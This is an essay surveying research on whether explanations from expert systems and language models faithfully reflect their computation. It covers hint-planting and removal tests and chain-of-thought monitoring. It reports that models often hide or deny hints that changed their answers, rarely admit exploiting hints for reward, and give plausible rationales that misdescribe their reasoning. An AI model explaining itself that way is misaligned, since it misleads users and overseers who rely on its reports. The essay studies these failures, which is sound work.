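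*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people respond to whether a language model's answers are consistent, but less to whether they are correct. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. This is a concern for reconstruction, which replaces the false starts and unresolved details of a trace with a single coherent argument. An engineer reading the trace for the dam might become suspicious if it recorded the pipes as broken in one step and intact in another. REX would look for a coherent path, so its explanation could omit the contradiction.

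## How did the same worry return with machine-learned models?

Wick and Thompson had a readable trace and chose not to replay it, but people who want to explain a neural network rarely have that choice. A network learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers, which it combines with its input to produce an output. Logging every multiplication would give a complete trace in a sense, but not a readable one. People could read MYCIN's trace because programmers had given each element of a rule a meaning and an English template, and nobody does this for the numbers in a network.

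Most explanations of networks therefore come from something built afterwards. Often this is a second, simpler model that imitates the network's outputs, as Confalonieri and colleagues describe. Other methods highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output, or train another network to write explanations, as the Frogger researchers did. *Explaining Explaining* objects that research on explainable AI focuses on rationales that are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for a prediction. Reconstruction had been one of several designs for expert systems, but it became the usual one for networks, mainly because there was nothing readable to replay.

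### Explanations after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that researchers used "interpretable" to mean two different things. Transparency means that people understand how a model works. Post-hoc interpretability means that they can get useful information about its predictions afterwards, such as a written rationale or a list of similar cases, even if they don't understand how it works.

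Using rules does not guarantee transparency. In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could work through all its calculations in a reasonable time, so a long list of rules can be less transparent than a small network. MYCIN's rules were numbered past 500, and the system as a whole would probably fail this test, though a physician could read any one of its rules.

Lipton also observes that people may decide by one process and explain by another, so they are interpretable only after the fact. Wick had used a similar observation to recommend reconstruction. Lipton also sees an advantage in explaining after the fact, because designers can explain an opaque model without making its predictions worse. But human explanations can also mislead. In college admissions, praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Designers who adjust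 a model's explanations until people are satisfied may, deliberately or not, end up with "misleading but plausible explanations".

One of Lipton's examples shows what such an explanation could hide. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risks. They did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would therefore have given them less treatment. An explainer that relied on a medical textbook would be unlikely to cite asthma as a reason for a low risk rating. It would cite a more plausible reason, such as the patient's age, and the physician would not learn that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk, a flaw that should stop the hospital from using it.

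Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, worried about how researchers test explanations. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as possible within a given format, such as a decision tree of limited size, and persuasive if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user's knowledge or preferences. People tend to trust and understand explanations that fit what they already expect, so an explanation can score well in a study of users' reactions because it agrees with a mistaken user. Journals then publish the highest-scoring methods and other researchers copy them, perhaps without knowing that the scores came from persuasion.

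Herman's first remedy is to build the explanation in two steps. A researcher might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep, then cut it to ten levels so that people can read it. If the full tree matched 97% of the model's predictions and the short one 88%, making the tree readable would have lowered its agreement with the model by nine percentage points. Cutting the tree is much like trimming a trace, except that even the full tree only imitates the model.

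The other remedy is to state how far an explanation bends towards the user. Herman gives users a "conviction" *C* between 0 and 1, for how strongly they trust their own judgement over the explanation, and adds a penalty for contradicting them:

*C* × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.8 and the user expects 0.4. If the explainer minimizes this penalty plus its squared distance from the model, its prediction will be (0.8 + 0.4*C*)/(1 + *C*). This gives 0.8 when *C* is 0, 0.72 when *C* is 0.25, and 0.6 when *C* is 1. The explanation still distorts the model, but anyone can now see by how much. Herman concedes that recording what users know takes substantial resources, and that any influence the formula leaves out will keep distorting explanations unnoticed.

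### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged people to stop using such explanations where lives or liberty are at stake. A black box is a model that outsiders can't follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it could replace the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which.

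This argument treats every omission as an error, but MYCIN's explanations left out most of the trace and were still true. Rudin's case is stronger against explanations that match a model's predictions but name the wrong cause. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with it. If so, ProPublica made the opposite error to the explanations in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, which hid the use of race.

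Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, though people could overlook this label as easily as one on RIETO's answers.

Rudin argues that a better solution is a model that people can read. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped much more, because the team could find and correct mistakes in the data.

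This is close to Swartout's answer to MYCIN, which was to improve the reasoning until an accurate report of it made sense. It works best when the inputs already mean something to people, as age and past convictions do, and is harder with language. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on networks that are easier to read, but they would have to be much larger to perform as well as ordinary networks, which is currently impractical for language models.

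### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness (Moore and Paris's "fidelity"), or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A network that learns to write explanations from human examples may well produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. They think the worst case may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about a defendant and mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

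In "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A MYCIN engineer could check an explanation against the program's trace, but a neural network's user has no comparable record.

Measuring whether an explanation improves people's decisions also doesn't show whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. The gains from language-model explanations on the LSAT questions are therefore not evidence that those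 explanations described how the model reached its answers.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that making plausibility a goal is an ethical problem. The aim of convincing users differs from the users' own aim of finding out whether to believe the system.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that no explanation of a complicated model will be perfectly faithful. Any simplification loses information, so a critic will always find a case where it fails. But they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, and decide whether that is enough. They also think claims that a model is inherently interpretable need to be checked. Some researchers had made that claim about attention, the part of a network that weights different words in its input, but later work cast doubt on it.

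Their graded faithfulness may resemble REX's adjustable coupling, but REX's operator could set the coupling in advance. With a network, researchers usually have to produce the explanation first and then find out how closely it corresponds to the computation.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one small case in which researchers could compare a network's line of reasoning with its line of explanation. It summarizes research by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into units that respond to recognizable things, such as a number ending in 6, and traced how these units affected one another and the output.

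The model was not designed as a calculator, and it did not add 36 and 59 the way schools teach. It used two routes at once:

1. One route estimated the size of the answer. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a total near 92.
2. The other fixed the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

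The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Being three too low did no harm.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. They traced the computation again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes to the answer.

The reply is a good justification, because a child could follow it and use it for other sums. It is also partly right about the process, since both methods use the fact that 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. But the reply describes carrying, whereas the researchers found that the model used an estimate.

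This is much like Wick's specialist, who fills gaps in memory from a textbook. The model's equivalent of the textbook is what people have written about addition. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating such written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without a guide.

The comparison fails in one respect, because Wick's specialist remembers some of the steps and connects them, while the model could have written its reply without drawing on its own computation. Anyone who knew the question, the answer and the school method could have written the same thing, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard the reply shows no self-knowledge.

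Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools themselves, so it could have missed a carrying step. The two routes do have some experimental support. The model also used the last-digit unit to predict a year in a citation, and when the researchers replaced that unit with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, also describes work at MIT which found that language models add by representing numbers as points on spirals, which is also not a method taught in schools.

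Language models sometimes describe their work accurately. They often write out a chain of thought, a series of steps before the answer that can help produce it. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and Anthropic's researchers also found that step in its internal activity.

Barez and colleagues argue that a mismatch is likely because a network does many things in parallel, while a written explanation describes one step after another and so can follow only one of the routes that affected the answer. This cannot be the whole reason. For 36 plus 59, the sentence "I estimated a total just above 90 and worked out that it ended in 5" describes both routes. Barez and colleagues also require a faithful explanation to include only the causes that mattered, not every operation. Anthropic's suggestion about where the model learned its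 words explains more of the mismatch in this example.

Many researchers nevertheless rely on the reasoning that models write out. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, the latest from June 2025, and estimate that 217 of them treat it as a true account of the model's reasoning and base a method or a safety argument on it. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so. A language model did the initial sorting from excerpts, so the overall number is approximate.

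### Reasoning written from the answer

Claude was explaining its own sum, but in *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) one model writes the reasoning for another model's answer. The researchers want this reasoning to train small "student" models, which learn more from worked solutions than from bare answers. Companies often hide the reasoning of their best models. Wang and colleagues tried three published methods of extracting it from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and recovered none of it. In one attempt the model used 9,949 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returned only a final answer.

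RECAST does without the hidden reasoning:

1. The target model answers a question.
2. A second model, the decoder, receives the question and the complete answer. It writes a first-person account that runs from understanding the problem to checking the result.
3. A third model removes statements of the final answer and any mention of how the account came about.
4. The program adds the final answer at the end and stores the result as an example for the student.

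By default, the account must be at least as long as the target's answer. If it is shorter, the program prompts the decoder for more derivations, alternatives and checks. The instructions call for "the reasoning process that I went through", including which approaches "I" considered and why "I" abandoned one. The decoder has no record of what the target model abandoned, if anything, so it has to infer this from the answer or make it up.

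Wang and colleagues call the account a "proxy" for the hidden reasoning and accept that it may be a post-hoc rationalization. They use "auditable", a word in the system's full name, to mean only that the account is orderly and self-contained and does not give away the answer early. But their cleaning step removes the same admission from the training examples, so someone who read one without the paper would see a first-person report of reasoning that may never have happened.

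This could matter less for teaching than for a user who wants to know why a model gave its advice. A textbook solution is useful even if nobody discovered the answer that way. The student also sees only the question when it is used, so it might learn to reach answers by using the decoder's invented explanation as its own line of reasoning. It is still unknown whether this works, because Wang and colleagues did not test a student. They ran their system on a single mathematics problem to check that its parts worked together.

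Other researchers have used a similar procedure to create a fault on purpose. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a model on prompts that give the correct answer and request "plausible reasoning" to support it. One problem is to find how many swaps would make the string 10001111001110 alternate between 1 and 0. The prompt gives the answer as −1, meaning it is impossible. A sound argument is easy to find, since the string has eight ones and six zeros and would need seven of each, but a model trained this way learns to defend an answer it already has. RECAST's student does not see the answer in advance, which may keep it from learning the same habit. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also treats rationalization as a fault to reduce when a model writes reasoning backwards from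 an answer.

Models can also settle on an answer early without such a prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compared a model's average internal state before it gave one answer with its average state before it gave another. The difference between the two could be used to predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the internal state along that difference could change the answer, so the early signal was probably part of the cause. When pushed towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts that supported it. At other times its facts were true but the answer did not follow from them, and often both the facts and the logic were wrong.

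*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) sensibly proposes that a model that writes a plausible rationale deserves credit for generating a rationale but not, on that basis alone, for explaining the decision. The rationale may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses or communicating a possible reason.

### Did Wick and Thompson anticipate this?

Historians of explainable AI know Wick and Thompson's work. Confalonieri and colleagues use the pair's 1992 article to describe one of the two main views of explanation in expert systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) cite the 1989 paper. So does *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* (2021), which is about explaining predictions with knowledge of the field and similar past cases.

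They appear much less in the work that developed the worry about networks. Lipton does not cite them, and neither does Herman, whose references do include a 1989 survey of ways to obtain knowledge from experts. Wang and colleagues present RECAST as a descendant of methods for training small models on the reasoning of larger ones, and do not mention REX. There may still have been some influence, because ideas also spread through teaching and conversation. But a simpler explanation for the resemblance is that anyone who needs an understandable account of an obscure process may think of building one separately.

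Wick and Thompson therefore "anticipated" later work in the sense that they had the idea first, but not in the sense that later researchers took it from them. They did not foresee systems whose reasoning nobody could read. The worry came more from people who disagreed with them or had doubts, such as Moore and Paris, who put fidelity first, and Kühn and Birk, who asked whether their own program deceived its users. The vocabulary also has a separate history, since Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper, published four years before Wick and Thompson's.

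The designs also differ in ways that affect how far a user can trust them:

| | REX | Claude explaining 36 + 59 | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| What writes the explanation | A separate program | The model that gave the answer | A second model |
| Is the separation declared? | Yes, in the published design | No, the reply reads as a report | In the paper, but not in the training examples |
| Where its knowledge comes from | Causes and effects that people wrote down | Patterns learned from text | Patterns learned from text |
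| What it must keep from the reasoning | Whatever clues the operator requires | Nothing that anyone has specified | Only the question and the answer |
| Record to check it against | A readable trace | Internal activity that researchers can partly decode | Hidden reasoning that the company does not release |

REX's explanation of the dam did not mention the separation, but an engineer who knew the design would know to ask what the expert system had used. Nothing in Claude's reply prompts a reader to ask the same question, and the word "I" makes people more likely to take the reply as a memory.

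People could also correct REX's knowledge. If the textbook representation wrongly stated that erosion breaks pipes, an engineer could find that link and delete it. Nobody can find a single entry in a language model that makes it describe carrying when it explains addition, so to change its explanations, people usually have to train it again and check what else has changed.

The loss of a readable trace matters most. Anyone who doubted REX's account of the dam could compare it with the expert system's rules in a few minutes. Anthropic's researchers need a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words, and they still see only part of the computation.

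## How can one test whether an explanation matches the computation?

In an expert system with a trace, an engineer can compare the explanation with the record and count what they share. Let *E* be the set of statements in the explanation and *T* the set of rules that fired. Two ratios describe the overlap:

share of the explanation found in the trace = |*E* ∩ *T*| / |*E*|

share of the trace found in the explanation = |*E* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

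Suppose the program for the broken-down car fires 12 rules before it concludes that the fuel filter is at fault, and the explainer then makes five statements to the driver. Two of the statements, that the ignition and the cooling passed their tests, match rules that fired. The explanation therefore matches the computation in 2/5, or 40%, of its statements, and covers 2/12, or about 17%, of the rules that fired.

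The 17% shows only that the explanation is short, which the driver probably wanted. The 40% looks more worrying, because three of the five statements came from somewhere else, but it doesn't show what they were. Two very different explanations could get these same scores. In one, the three statements are background: a clogged filter holds back petrol, an engine without petrol stops, and filters clog with age. The driver then has a brief but true account of how the program worked, plus some facts about cars. In the other, the three statements are an invented argument: the engine spluttered, spluttering means a shortage of petrol, and this led the program to the filter.

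High scores are no more reliable. An explanation that cites only two record-keeping rules scores 100% on the first ratio but gives the driver no useful information. Wallis and Shortliffe's statement that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia matches no single rule, so it would count as absent from the trace, even though it follows from the rules it replaced. The scores also depend on how the evaluator divides the text into statements. Joining the three background facts into one statement raises the first ratio from 40% to 67%.

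### Removing a rule

A better test is to delete a rule that the explanation cites and run the case again. If the conclusion changes, the system depended on that rule; otherwise, the explainer may have cited something the system never used. REX may cite a link that exists only in the textbook knowledge, in which case the expert system has no corresponding rule to delete.

The engineer can also delete a rule the system used and see whether the explanation changes. This is informative only if the conclusion stays the same, because any explainer will produce a new explanation for a new conclusion. Suppose the car program can conclude that the filter is at fault either by elimination or from a fuel pressure reading. If the engineer deletes the elimination rule, the program will use the pressure reading instead. A trace-based explainer will then mention the pressure, while a loosely coupled one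 may still cite the spluttering.

| Change to the system | Trace-based explainer | Loosely coupled reconstructive explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule that the explanation cites | The conclusion changes or becomes less certain, unless another rule takes over | The conclusion often stays the same, because the system may not have used the rule |
| Delete a rule that the system used, where the conclusion survives | The explanation changes to follow the new route | The explanation can stay the same |

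Redundant rules complicate the test in the first row. In MYCIN, two rules with certainty factors of .7 gave a conclusion a factor of .91, and deleting one would leave it at .7. An engineer who looked only at the conclusion, and not at its certainty factor, would wrongly decide that the deleted rule had no effect. RIETO shares a knowledge base with the planner, so the engineer would have to delete the rule from the planner's copy alone. Otherwise RIETO's answer might change because RIETO had lost the rule too.

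The test also requires judging what the explanation claims. Deleting the fact that a clogged filter holds back petrol changes nothing, because the program didn't use it, and deleting the link from spluttering changes nothing either. Only the link is a false report, because the explanation presents only the link as the program's reason. A failed test need not matter to a user who cares only whether the plan is good, as in Kühn and Birk's argument from three solutions.

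### Removing the written reasoning

Researchers cannot delete a single rule from a language model as neatly as from an expert system, but they can delete its chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. The model writes this reasoning first, then uses the text as input for the answer. Lanham and colleagues ran this test in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), they argued that if the answer stays the same, the reasoning was post hoc and there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. By this measure, faithfulness rose with size in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and fell in larger ones.

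The fall may partly reflect the models' ability. A large model can answer many questions without writing anything down, so it has another route to the answer, like the car program with its pressure reading. An unchanged answer then shows that the model did not need the written steps, but they may still accurately describe what it did. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the written reasoning is weak evidence about the computation if changing it leaves the answer the same, and that a connection is more plausible if changing it reliably changes the answer.

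*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they settle on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, so the same model might pass a removal test on hard problems and fail it on easy ones.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can also introduce a cause themselves by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and they can check whether the model's explanation includes the hint among the reasons for its answer.

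Turpin and colleagues introduced the method for chains of thought in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the example questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the reasoning written before the answers never mentioned them. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did not mention the position of the stockings.

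Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint and again examined the text written before the answer. Young reports that this text acknowledged the hints that had changed the answer 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In a further experiment, models learned through training to exploit hints for reward, and their text acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

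Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs with a written hint, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning before each answer admitted relying on the hint. A second procedure counted any reasoning that contained a telltale word, such as "professor", as an admission, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

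| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Admitted, according to Claude | Admitted, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
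| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor is second from the bottom in one column and at the top of the other. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often found that their reasoning did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention may be enough for a reader watching for outside influence, but a reader asking why the model chose its answer needs to know that the opinion decided it.

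Claude's overall figures ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of admission and possible updates to the model. A percentage from one of these tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hint was worded and what instructions the judge was given.

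Models acknowledged the hint much less often in the final reply, which is what most users read, than in their reasoning. A rougher count based on keywords found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the replies that gave the answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The reply is the model's line of explanation, and it often left out an influence that the model had already written down. Reading both texts helps, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found no acknowledgement in either for 11.8% of 10,506 answers that followed a hint.

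Some models deny an influence instead of just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although hints had changed their answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts the influence into the model's reasoning before it answers. One inserted thought is that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The paper then tests whether the model discloses this reason after acting on it. As the title indicates, models tend not to.

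Admitting what led to an answer doesn't make the answer any better. In Young's experiment, a model that wrote "the professor chose B, so I choose B" would have given a faithful explanation of a wrong answer.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since any readable account of a network must leave something out. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, finding that at least 80% of the reasoning texts written before hinted answers did not mention the hint. They then applied removal tests to the texts that had failed the hint test.

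In one test, researchers replaced all of the model's written reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases. Another test is closer to deleting a rule from an expert system. Researchers train the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then ask the question again without letting it write out any reasoning. For one model, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it.

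They also separated two ways in which a hint can act. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* and *c*ₕ the reasoning the model wrote for each, and *p* the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions, the effects are:

effect through the reasoning = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

For the first, the model receives the plain question and the reasoning it wrote when given the hint. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more likely for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not name the professor. The reasoning therefore helped cause the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. Still, a reader could not know that a professor's opinion had shaped the reasoning.

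Zaman and Srivastava's last argument is less convincing. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated how often at least one of several would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90% with 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and most users see only one attempt. They reply that more attempts hardly raised the figure for other hints, which they would not expect if mentions came at random. But a near-zero chance on each attempt would produce the same result.

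Their automatic judge was also poor at recognizing mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated the removal tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Another test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses how the model will answer the altered one. It then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation. If the explanation reveals what the answer depended on, the second guess should be more accurate.

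Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The altered question described another case from the same data that differed in at most two features, such as age. Five other models served as predictors. The researchers chose at random whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer.

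If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 79% would score 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. No explanation could have brought the score to 100%, because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For one model that scored about 36%, this inconsistency alone put the ceiling at about 78%.

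In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong guess. Researchers asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable but did not describe what the choice depended on.

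Mayne and colleagues also made the comparison Nisbett and Wilson asked for, replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored slightly higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the replacements still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, although they were written without any knowledge of how the other model worked. Most of what helped the predictors was a sensible account of the question, which a reconstructive explainer could also supply.

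In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one conversation, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code and reported in 26 of 30 attempts that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts. This is a removal test on the question, and with 30 attempts for each version, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

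They then trained two small models to say, after answering, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other as well as itself, so this experiment found no sign of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues used different models and a different task, so both results may be right. Training larger and smaller models to write full explanations after their answers gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

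Both groups used models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also included human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

### Training to pass

Once a test gives a score, developers can train models to raise it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when the reasoning it wrote before an answer helped another model predict its answer to an altered question. If the reasoning failed, the model rewrote it to state that a hint had influenced the answer, and trained on the new version. The added statement is a reconstruction, but an experiment had shown it to be true.

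On questions with planted hints, the training added 35 points to a score that penalizes both missed and false admissions. On questions altered in more varied ways, the predictor's accuracy rose by 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to hints against an answer rather than for it. A model may therefore learn to mention the kinds of hint researchers plant without reporting its reasons much more fully in general.

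### What the tests miss

A planted hint tests for one cause the researchers already know about, so it cannot reveal a bias nobody suspects. Mayne and colleagues add that the method stops working as models improve, because better models are less easily swayed by hints. If a model followed a hint on only 1% of Young's 498 questions, researchers would have about five answers to examine.

Testing whether an explanation helps predict behaviour has the opposite weakness, since it can reward an explanation that gets the computation wrong. Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 would help a reader predict its answer to nearly any other sum. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations concern behaviour and not internal computation. They also gave a predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, and the predictor did no better than with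 the conversation alone. The descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one led to the other.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, so a single run is not conclusive. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, so some of the changes in answers may have been due to chance. Asking for an explanation can also change a model's answer, as it can with people.

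Researchers also have less and less text to test, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to AISI's figures for mathematics, given by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. When a model answers this way, researchers have no written reasoning to remove or to search for a hint, and must rely on its behaviour and whatever they can decode of its internal activity.
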